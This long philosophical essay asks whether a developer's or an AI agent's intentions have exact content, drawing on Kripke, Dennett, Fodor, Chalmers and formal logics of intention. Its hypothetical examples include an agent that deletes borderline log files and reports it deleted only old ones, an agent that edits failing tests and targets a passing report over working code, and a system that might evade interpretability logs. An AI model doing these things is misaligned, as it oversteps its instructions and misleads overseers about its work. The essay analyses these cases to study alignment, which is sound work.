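Holton's critics say that ordinary intentions can explain the same cases. In a review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet considers Holton's example of a fallen tree that someone might clear in several ways. Ginet redescribes this person as having one full intention, to go through a sequence of steps until the tree is gone. The person with the library books could also have one full intention, to return the books if the library is open and renew them if it isn't.

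These descriptions seem to predict much the same behaviour. If they differ only in convenience, there is no single correct list of what she intends, even though her plan is clear. The exact-intention assumption requires such a list, so a clear plan alone does not satisfy it.

### "Delete the old log files"

An intention can also be vague. Suppose the developer tells the agent to delete the old log files from a server, which holds 365 files, one for each age from 1 to 365 days. She has no cutoff in mind, but everyone would agree that files under 30 days old are not old and that files aged 180 days or more are. The 150 files in between are borderline. The agent deletes all 276 files aged 90 days or more and reports that it has deleted the old files and no others. It is unclear whether this is what she intended.

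If epistemicists are right, "old" has a sharp but unknown cutoff here, so the agent's report is either true or false. It is true only if the cutoff is exactly 90 days. If we treat all 151 cutoffs from 30 to 180 days as equally likely, the chance that the report is true is less than 1%. The chance that the cutoff is lower than 90 days is 60 in 151, or about 40%. In that case, every deleted file was old, and the agent's only mistake was leaving some old files behind.

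The developer never thought of a cutoff, so any cutoff must come from outside her mind. Epistemicists say that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Even if the word "old" has a sharp boundary, it still has to be argued that her intention has the same one.

Supervaluationists, such as the philosopher Kit Fine, say instead that there are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither true nor false. Here each cutoff from 30 to 180 days is acceptable, so "the 200-day file is old" is true, "the 10-day file is old" is false, and "the 90-day file is old" is neither. The agent's report is also neither, because it holds on one cutoff and fails on the other 150.

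Under this approach, an agent can still treat borderline files wrongly. Suppose it deletes a borderline file that is 100 days old and keeps one that is 150 days old. Every acceptable cutoff that counts the 100-day file as old also counts the 150-day file as old, so no cutoff justifies this choice. A stranger consequence is that it is true that some cutoff separates the old files from the rest, but it is not true of any particular number that it is the cutoff.

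Degree theorists say that a statement can be partly true. Suppose the degree to which a file is old is the share of acceptable cutoffs that would count it as old. The 90-day file is then old to degree 61/151, or 0.40. To evaluate the agent's report, we also need a rule for combining the degrees of 365 files. The usual rule in fuzzy logic, a logic of degrees of truth, gives a combined claim the degree of its least true part. An alternative is to take the average. The table compares the verdicts on three deletions.

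| What the agent deletes | Files deleted | Unknown sharp cutoff | All acceptable cutoffs | Degree (weakest part) | Degree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or older | 276 | True only if the cutoff is 90 | Neither true nor false | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 180 days or older | 186 | True only if the cutoff is 180 | Neither true nor false | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Everything | 365 | False | False | 0 | 0.72 |

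Neither rule for combining degrees gives sensible results. If the overall score is that of the weakest part, the cautious agent that deletes only clearly old files scores almost zero, because it keeps a 179-day file that is almost certainly old. Even the best possible cutoff, 105 days, scores only about 0.50. If the overall score is the average, an agent that wipes the server, including yesterday's logs, does nearly as well as the cautious one. A degree theorist could devise a better rule, but the developer's intention doesn't determine which rule to use.

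The supervaluationist treatment seems to fit this case best, since it doesn't assign the developer a cutoff she never considered. But it needs a set of acceptable cutoffs, and the figures of 30 and 180 days were only assumptions. "Clearly old" is vague too, and probably no fact about the developer makes a 180-day file clearly old and a 179-day file borderline.

In practice, a weaker claim is often enough, such as that the agent deleted no file that was clearly not old. All three treatments can agree that the first two deletions in the table satisfy this claim and the third violates it. We can check the claim without knowing exactly what the developer intended, as long as we don't apply it to files anywhere near the borderline.

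### Projects that no single step settles

Many projects consist of small steps, and no single step seems to decide whether the project succeeds. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives an extreme example. A woman wears a device that delivers a constant electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1000. At each stage she may raise the setting by one in return for a large sum, say $100,000, but she can never lower it. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth the money. But at setting 1000 she would be in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

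Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed that she ought to stop at some hidden point. Suppose she tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. Since the lowest and highest settings feel very different, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often she uses each description. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. She should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money will no longer make up for the extra pain.

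In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how the pain feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also give a case with no hidden point to find. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every choice a smoker faces is then the same, so if her preferences are stable, standard rational choice theory allows her to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few and then quit, even though that seems perfectly reasonable.

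Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is that most of our projects are vague, including the project of leading a life relatively free of pain. They compare it with writing a book. An author puts down the newspaper one Sunday afternoon and goes back to work. She could have read one more article and still finished the book, and the same is true of every other time she chose to write. But if she had always read one more article, there would be no book. They conclude that her project requires her to write often enough, and permits but does not require her to write at any particular moment. A person can therefore act irrationally over a year without doing anything irrational at any moment in it. The self-torturer is rational if she stops at a point that gives her enough money and not too much pain.

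Bratman proposed that she decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25 and keep to that decision, because if she abandons it she can expect to continue to 1000 and regret doing so. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before the end, since the end is plainly unacceptable. If she goes on to 26 and stops there, she is richer and feels no different than she did at 25. White (2017) finds both approaches incomplete and proposes a third.

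Others doubt that these projects are vague at all. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so less pain is better and there is no vague standard of "little enough" to meet. An averaging argument also counts against the puzzle. If a hundred increases together do more harm than the money is worth, then the average increase does more harm than good, so at least one of them is not worth taking. This assumes that the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its steps, which Tenenbaum and Raffman would not grant. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case for revising rational choice theory fails if vague projects are instances of the paradox of the heap. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains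 does. Everyone already has to solve that paradox, whatever they think about rational choice.

The averaging argument is persuasive if the steps have separate values that add up, but it shows only that some step is bad, not which one. Suppose the developer wants a small patch and approves the agent's changes one line at a time. No single line makes the patch large, so she might approve three thousand of them and end up with a patch she clearly did not want. Whether or not her intention has a hidden limit, she would do better to review the whole patch from time to time.

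### Whether people have an intent to align with

Some critics think intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its principal wants, is incoherent because people have no unified intent. A single person has conflicting urges, and a group of developers has many more.

The critics point out that any instruction in ordinary language leaves something open. The AI can ask about it, but the answer will leave something open too. Or it can use its own judgment, and then it has to decide how far to go and what to sacrifice, as its developers would. It has to weigh fast code against code that is easy to maintain, and notice when they ask for something they would regret. To do all this reliably, it would need to know what its developers would want on reflection. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they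 knew more and had thought longer. If the AI couldn't make these judgments reliably, it would sooner or later depart from what its developers want. The critics conclude that intent alignment either becomes a much more ambitious goal or fails.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI systems that follow instructions, agreed that long-term intent alignment is more or less incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions. But he uses "intent alignment" to mean following a person's instructions as that person intended them in the short term, which he thinks is coherent, though not free of problems. The critics answer that the same difficulty arises in the short term. Suppose a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which the developers give instructions. If the AI obeys him, it seems to care about the channel and not the developers. If it ignores him, it must be relying on some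 other understanding of what the developers want.

The hijacked channel is a serious problem, but it is about whose instructions to follow, and it would arise even if every instruction were as exact as an order to delete one named file. This problem does not undermine Herd's main point. Conflicting urges are desires, and on Bratman's account people can have conflicting desires without having conflicting intentions. A gap is not a contradiction either. "Delete the old log files" clearly settles what to do with 215 of the 365 files, so an agent can clearly follow it or fail to, even though it leaves the other 150 unsettled.

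Herd may even have conceded too much, since a partial plan for next year can be as coherent as one for this afternoon. But the critics are right that something other than the instruction has to fill the gaps. An agent that fills many of them using its own judgment could do many things its principal neither intended nor ruled out.

### What asking can settle

The agent could have asked the developer about the log files before deleting any. If it had shown her a list of the 276 files and she had approved it, no borderline cases would have remained. She might have been deciding on the spot instead of reporting what she had meant, but that would matter only if the files had already been deleted and someone were asking whether she had intended it.

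An answer in words may reduce the vagueness without removing it. If she says "anything over three months", the agent may still not know whether that means 90 days or 92, or whether to count from a file's first entry or its last. "Ninety days or more since the last entry" leaves no doubt about any file on this server. So for a known set of files, a couple of questions can remove all vagueness about age.

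Asking helps only if someone thinks of the right question. Suppose the company's auditors need one of the logs from 200 days ago. The file is clearly old, so the agent has no reason to ask about it, and the developer may approve a list that includes it. Similarly, she could have prevented the billing outage by saying which programs rely on the date function, but only if she or the agent had suspected that any did.

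Asking also takes time, and people make partial plans and delegate them to save time. Bratman and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding when their agent should reconsider a plan. Its plans save it no thinking if it reconsiders at every surprise, but if it rarely does, it continues with plans it would have abandoned on reflection. An agent that asks separately about 150 borderline files makes the developer do the work she delegated. It would do better to delete the 186 clearly old files, leave the rest alone and ask her once for a cutoff, since she can delete a file later but may be unable to recover a deleted one.

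## Whether there is a fact about what an agent intends

If the developer tells the agent to delete every log file whose last entry is at least 90 days old, she seems to intend something definite. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that casts doubt even on intentions like hers. If the argument succeeds, there is no fact about what anybody intends, and the first claim of the exact-intention assumption is false.

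### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example comes from arithmetic. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

"Plus" and "quus" give the same answer for every sum she has done, so her past answers fit both equally well.

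Kripke admits that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about the speaker should make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. He is asking whether any fact settles what she meant, not how she can be sure of it. He argues that if she can't find such a fact even under these conditions, it doesn't exist.

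The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts at least ten candidates for this fact. One is an instruction she gave herself, perhaps to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for small heaps but not for larger ones. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule too. A mental image has the same problem, because something still has to determine how it applies to a new case.

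Addition is surely the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact here. A speaker also doesn't seem to find out what she means by "plus" by looking for the simplest theory of her own past behaviour.

An agent who compares herself to an adding machine still faces the sceptic's question. A real machine handles only finitely many numbers, and it can break. To say which of its outputs are malfunctions, we have to know which function its designer meant it to compute, and the sceptic can ask what made that the intended function.

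If no fact settles what she meant yesterday, none settles what she means today. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". To avoid it, he proposed that other speakers may properly say she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, even though nothing about her alone makes it true. Simon Blackburn objected that the community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask the same question about it.

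### From meaning to intention

Kripke sometimes put the puzzle in terms of intention. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces a passage in which Kripke considers someone who is confident that he always intended "68 + 57" to denote 125. This person can't be relying on an instruction about that particular sum, because he never gave himself one.

The sceptic's argument also applies to intentions because they, like rules, can be followed or broken. Someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday fulfils the intention by going but not by staying at home. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the sceptic relies only on features of content, so the argument should work against anything that has content, whether or not it is language.

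Suppose the developer has a standing intention that her project's tests should pass. A sceptic suggests that she has really intended them to "quass". A test quasses if it passes while the project has fewer than 10,000 tests, or if it fails once the project has 10,000 or more. Her project has never been that large, so everything she has done fits both intentions. She can reply that she never wanted any test to fail, but the sceptic will reinterpret "fail" as well. This problem is worse than the vagueness of "old log files", because the sceptic casts doubt on the clear cases too.

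### Dispositions

A common reply is that the woman was disposed to answer 125. Even before anyone asks, it can be true that she would answer 125, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Likewise, the developer would be alarmed if her ten-thousandth test failed.

A person's dispositions cover more sums than she has actually done, but still only finitely many. Some numbers are so large that the woman would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass would survive the journey, so a person might have dispositions about sums she could never reach. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to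 do the sums. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes this to show that she has the potential to be world champion.

This limit matters less for most intentions than for addition. The developer, for example, could say of each log file on her server whether she wants it deleted. Mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he intends to add and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means whatever function he computes, and he gets it right every time. Similarly, on this view, a developer who reliably types the wrong server's name when she is tired would intend to wipe that server.

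Jared Warren proposed counting only what people do in normal conditions, so that someone means addition if, when clear-headed, she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that she might mean some other function and make mistakes about it even with a clear head. It is hard to exclude this possibility without saying what she means, which is what Warren set out to explain. Kripke's main objection was that dispositions determine what she would answer, not what she ought to answer. Many philosophers now deny that meaning creates obligations, but most agree that it must make some answers correct and others incorrect.

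### Natural properties

David Lewis thought the simple reply to the sceptic is correct. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who quadds starts doing something different. Nothing about the woman amounts to an intention to switch, so she intends to add. This reply works only if some ways of going on really are more alike than others. Lewis held that they are, because some properties are more natural than others, and a more natural property is more eligible to be what someone intends. Green, for example, is more natural than "grue", which means green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

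Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), gave a second reason for needing natural properties. He asked what happens if we require only that a person's beliefs and desires make sense of what she does. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in everything she will ever observe or do, but the parts she never sees are pleasant in one and horrible in the other. A reasonable interpretation is that she gives the pleasant world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the horrible world a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0, for an expected value of 9. If we swap the two worlds, so that she thinks the horrible one is more likely and prefers it, the expected value is still 9. This perverse interpretation therefore makes her choices look exactly as rational as the reasonable one does.

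Lewis's model left out a good deal, including the role of intentions, but he conjectured that the problem would remain even if everything omitted were added. (Theorems on inferring reward functions from behaviour make a similar point precise.) He concluded that an interpreter must also assume that people have broadly reasonable attitudes, and that natural properties help determine which attitudes are reasonable.

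Boghossian could see no notion of naturalness that applies both to properties like being green and to mathematical functions like addition. Another objection is that people usually know what they intend without reasoning about which properties are natural. If the structure of the world fixes what they intend, it is unclear why what they say they intend should carry special weight. David Chalmers finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to accept versions in which the world fixes content largely independently of the thinker.

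Even if Lewis is right, appealing to natural properties rules out quassing and little else. Most disputes about what an agent intends are between possible intentions that are both natural enough, such as getting the tests to pass and getting the test runner to report a pass.

Crispin Wright thinks no further fact has to explain what an intention covers. His example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. This intention might require him to act on an unlimited number of occasions, and Wright finds nothing mysterious in that, because intentions are ordinarily open-ended. Kripke thought it desperate to treat such states as basic, since it is unclear how a finite mind could be in one. Colin McGinn replied that lacking a theory of something is not a good reason to doubt that it exists. This seems fair as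 a defence of intentions in general, but it gives no method for deciding what a particular agent intends, especially if the agent can't tell us.

### Intentions as patterns

Other philosophers start with the observer. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. When a rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. She could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but first she would have to translate "same", and a different translation of that word would make the answer fit "undetached rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation right. *Indeterminacy*, an essay comparing Quine's thesis with quantum physics, points out that he takes the world itself to be determinate. A rabbit and a rabbit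 part are different things, and the doubt is about which of them the word stands for.

Donald Davidson extended this approach to the mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Davidson's project as working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. Lewis set himself a similar task but allowed his interpreter every physical fact about the person. Davidson's interpreter must assume that the speaker is mostly right and rational, since otherwise any belief could go with any remark. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit, but he compared them to measuring temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If that comparison holds, the interpretations don't conflict.

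Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its designers made it to do, and can predict that a smoke alarm will sound in smoke without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that something has beliefs and intentions if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

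Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that intentions are patterns in behaviour rather than a convenient fiction, and that they are as real as a centre of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a physical part of anything, but people can still be right or wrong about it. He tied patterns to compression. A picture of regular stripes fits in a small file, and adding random specks makes the file larger, so a pattern can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Millhouse, in a text reproduced by Geometry Matters, proposes a stricter test, under which a pattern is less real the more complicated the interpretation needed to find it.

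*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) uses a fable to show why such patterns matter. Scientists study two boxes joined by a wire. When they press one button on the first box, it sends a long string of bits and a red light goes on at the second. When they press the other button, the light is green. They can explain every microscopic step, but not why the colours come out so regularly, since the boxes go through different steps almost every time. The colours are regular because each box contains a store of facts. One button makes the first box send a sentence that is true according to its store, and the other a false one. The second box checks the sentence against its own store. Someone who refuses to describe the boxes in terms of truth and belief will miss the regularity.

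Two patterns can also be present in the same behaviour. Suppose a coding agent handles 10,000 failing tests, each time either repairing the code or editing the test. One observer says it intends to finish as quickly as possible, and another says it intends to change as few files as possible. Each observer correctly predicts 9,000 of the choices, and they are never wrong about the same one. Listing every choice takes 10,000 bits, but giving either observer's rule and listing its 1,000 exceptions takes about 4,700 bits plus the length of the rule. Both observers have therefore found a real pattern, although they disagree about 2,000 of the choices.

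If the agent's next 10,000 choices divide in the same way between the two interpretations, further observation will not favour either. Dennett would say that both patterns are present, and that there may be no further fact about which one is the agent's real intention. He can therefore hold that intentions are real without holding that there is always one correct answer to what an agent intends. He also thought that ties between really good interpretations were very unlikely. That may be true for people, because an interpretation has to fit an enormous amount of a person's life, but it is less clear for an agent observed only on coding tasks.

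Brons (2019) extends Dennett's analogy in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, arguing that reports of belief describe what people believe without specifying it, because no description captures all the detail. If the same is true of intentions, "she intended the tests to pass" could describe the developer well without being the exact content of anything in her mind.

### Intentions as inner states

Jerry Fodor thought that views like Dennett's let philosophers enjoy the benefits of talking about beliefs and desires without doing the hard work of saying what they are. He held that to intend something is to have an inner representation of it that plays a particular part in causing what one does. If he is right, the two observers are tied only because they lack evidence. The agent either has or doesn't have a representation of finishing quickly that steers its choices, and at most one of the observers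 may be right about the intention behind a given choice.

Dennett's counterexample came from a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know when playing against the program, but nothing in its code represented such a goal. The early queen moves resulted from many other rules. Fodor could say that the program had a tendency but no such intention, which seems reasonable. But then many of the intentions that people ascribe to machines, and perhaps to each other, may also be mere tendencies.

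Fodor also has to say what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. Fred Dretske starts with information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they can't misrepresent it. A state can misrepresent something only if it has the function of indicating it, and an animal's states can acquire such functions through learning. Ruth Millikan explains a thing's function by what earlier things of its kind did. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is their function. On her account, what a state represents depends on the conditions that enabled similar states to perform their function in the past.

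A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including lead pellets. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state that triggers the snap represents food, but not if it represents small dark things. On Millikan's theory it represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed something nutritious. But they were also swallowing flies, and Fodor objected that evolution can't determine which of two contents a state has if the two always went together in the past. So the realists can show that an agent has a definite inner state without showing that the state has a definite content.

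### Thermostats, frogs and coding agents

The exact-intention assumption applies to every agent, so it matters which things count as agents. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat that switches the heating on below 70 degrees as a minimal case of something with beliefs and desires, although the design stance predicts its behavior just as well. Fodor denied mental states even to single-celled organisms such as paramecia. On Dretske's account, engineers gave the thermostat's sensor the function of indicating temperature, so any goal the thermostat has belongs primarily to the engineers.

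If we say that a thermostat aims at something, it is hard to say exactly what. It might aim to keep the room at 70 degrees, its sensor at 70 degrees, or a metal strip bent at a certain angle. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the heating off even in a freezing room. The people who installed it would call this a failure because they wanted it to keep the room warm, but the thermostat does the same thing whichever of these aims we attribute to it.

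The test-passing agent is in some ways closer to the frog, because training shaped it much as evolution and learning shape animals. By Dretske's or Millikan's standards, it could have goals of its own. But if every repair that earned reward in training also made the test runner report a pass, then, as with the frog, the agent's history doesn't determine whether its inner state represents sound code, passing tests or a favourable report. Engineers can add training cases that distinguish between these, which an evolutionary biologist can't do for the frog's ancestors. That would rule out some contents, but there would always be others that the new cases didn't distinguish.

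### Reading attitudes off a network

Engineers have another advantage over anyone studying frogs or people, because they can inspect nearly everything that happens inside an artificial network. This brings them unusually close to the full access to the facts that Kripke's sceptic grants. Chalmers proposes using this access for what he calls propositional interpretability, which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that billing uses the date function or intending that the tests pass.

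To know what a system intends, we need to know both the proposition it represents and its attitude to that proposition. Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough, since the same concepts occur in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system may believe that a war has started without wanting one. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, it would record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. One could restrict the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most important ones.

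To produce such a log, researchers would need to know the network's structure, weights and activity, and relevant facts about its surroundings. They would also need a theory of which physical or computational conditions amount to having which attitude. Chalmers says that nobody has a nearly complete theory, though he expects partial ones to be possible. Most existing theories rely on information, use or both. In information-based theories, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, while in use-based theories, its content depends on what it leads the system to do.

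In early 2025, Chalmers found the available methods much better suited to identifying beliefs than goals. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from a network's activity whether a statement is true. One team trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read off which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activity representing a black piece to represent a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it represented the board. But researchers need to know the right answers before they can train a probe, and it is not obvious how they could know a system's goals without already having a way to identify them.

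Sparse auto-encoders break down a network's activity into separate features without requiring researchers to list the features in advance. One applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One of these units responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Such features mostly correspond to concepts, not to whole propositions or attitudes towards them. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences and may state goals outright, but it is often incomplete and sometimes gives false reasons for what the model does.

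Chalmers leaves several other problems open. What a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings as well as its internal workings, and a language model's attitudes may be about words or about the world. It is also unclear whether the log would describe the network or a character it plays. A sophisticated system might find ways to evade the log. Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by defining broader "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. This is a sensible way to start the research, but what a log records will then depend partly on how researchers define a goal.

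The philosophical disagreement could therefore reappear in the log. Suppose researchers find that a state in the test-passing agent was active in training whenever the tests passed, and now leads the agent to do whatever makes the test runner report a pass. A log based on information might record the goal "the tests pass", while one based on use might record "the runner reports a pass". The researchers would agree on every fact about the network and still have to decide which log to believe. If the agent's choices also changed with small changes in the prompt, both logs might lack a stable goal.

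## Formal definitions of intention and what they need as input

Computer scientists have been proposing formal definitions of goals and intentions since about 1990, some to design artificial agents and some to judge what existing agents have done. Researchers who want to log an AI system's goals could start from these definitions. If one of them succeeds, an investigator could use it to calculate what an agent intends from the facts about that agent.

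### Goals that an agent won't drop

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) turns Bratman's idea of intention as commitment into a formal logic. It starts from an agent's beliefs and goals, where a goal is anything true in all the possible futures that the agent has chosen to pursue. An agent x has a persistent goal that p when three things hold together:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, ALWAYS ¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

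The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". In words, the agent has the goal that p will be true later, it believes that p is not true now, and it won't drop the goal before it believes that p is true or that it never will be. A developer with a persistent goal that her tests pass keeps trying until she thinks they pass or thinks they can't.

No reasonable person holds onto a goal that firmly, so Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker version, in which the agent can also drop the goal when it stops believing some further condition, for instance that the project is still going ahead. Intending to do something is then, roughly, having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly.

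The definition has to separate what an agent intends from the side effects she expects. Suppose a patient wants a dentist to fill her tooth and believes that the filling will hurt. Every future she has chosen contains a filling and, as far as she believes, pain. The pain therefore counts as one of her goals, which sounds wrong, but it is not a persistent goal. If the dentist offers her an anaesthetic, she will drop the goal of being in pain without believing that she is already in pain or that she never will be. So she intends the filling but not the pain.

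This solution works only if the patient can stop believing that neither the filling nor the pain can happen without the other. If she could never give up that belief, she would keep the pain as a goal for exactly as long as she kept the filling as one, so the pain would be a persistent goal too. Such a fixed belief would be odd in a patient, but a simple program might well have one about the effects of its actions.

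In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic of belief, desire and intention that treats intention as primitive, meaning it isn't defined in other terms. Each of the three has its own operator, and axioms relate them (roughly, an agent must desire whatever it intends). *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) notes that one can find out what an agent built on this model intends by reading its code. The answer is exact because engineers write the intentions in explicitly. Nobody writes a list of intentions into a trained neural network, so this logic doesn't help with the test-passing agent.

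### What the law would require

Other researchers start from how courts define intent, because courts are likely to face harmful algorithms before legislators have written laws for them. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of intent in criminal law. A person directly intends what she aims at, whether or not she enjoys it, and also the means she uses to get it. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. A person can also intend a result that she doesn't expect to achieve. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill his target, since otherwise people could attempt crimes that were unlikely to succeed without being punished.

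A person obliquely intends a side effect if she knows that it is virtually certain to follow from her action. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes, and in England a jury may find that he intended their deaths. There is an exception for people whose purpose is to avoid that same harm, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house knowing that the fall will cause serious injury.

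Ashton set out seven requirements for a definition of intent that would suit algorithms. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, summarise them roughly as follows:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
2. The result only has to be foreseeable, not likely.
3. Foresight and causation are matters of what the agent believes.
4. Intent does not depend on success.
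5. An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the necessary steps towards it.
6. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect without wanting it.
7. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Foresight may be easier to establish for an algorithm than for a person. The judge in one murder trial reminded the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, but engineers can look inside an algorithm and see whether it misjudged the chance of some result. But Ashton points out that some of the most successful learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. They learn which actions tend to earn reward in which situations, and that is enough to play some games better than any human. An investigator who inspected such a system to see whether it had foreseen a harm might therefore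 find no prediction.

### Holding an outcome fixed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds a utility function and a causal model, which Cohen and Levesque's logic lacked. The utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome according to how much the agent values it. The causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and it lets us calculate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent assigns probabilities to the different ways the world might work and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

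Under one formal definition, an agent acts in order to affect something if it would have no reason to act were that thing already settled. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. So he intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

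This simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead, because either death alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason for planting the bomb if all of them were settled. Under the revised test, he intends to affect every outcome in that set.

To apply the test, we also need to know which other actions to compare, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. Their example shows how much depends on this set. A man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. To him, the money has a value of 5, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, which has a total value of 7.

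When the alternative is not working, staying at home would be worth 5 if only the money were guaranteed, 3 if only his girlfriend's admiration were guaranteed, and 8 if both were. Only 8 beats 7, so he intends both. The alternative could instead be the second job, perhaps because everyone expected him to take it. If his girlfriend would be impressed either way, the second job would be worth 9 and he would switch, so he intends only to impress her. His beliefs and preferences are the same in both calculations.

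Using every available action as the reference set doesn't always help. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist chooses between two programmes and values each supported school or clinic at 1. The first programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, the second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each costs him 1 in overheads. He picks the first, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, he would switch to the second, which would then leave 5 schools and 5 clinics supported and be worth 9. The definition therefore implies that he intends only to support schools, which is absurd. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the sensible answer that he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest principles for choosing the reference set, such as including what the agent would do by default or what society regards as the moral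 option, but accept that people may disagree about the right model.

So far the test identifies only which variables the agent intends to affect. A surgeon operating on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the result with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible.

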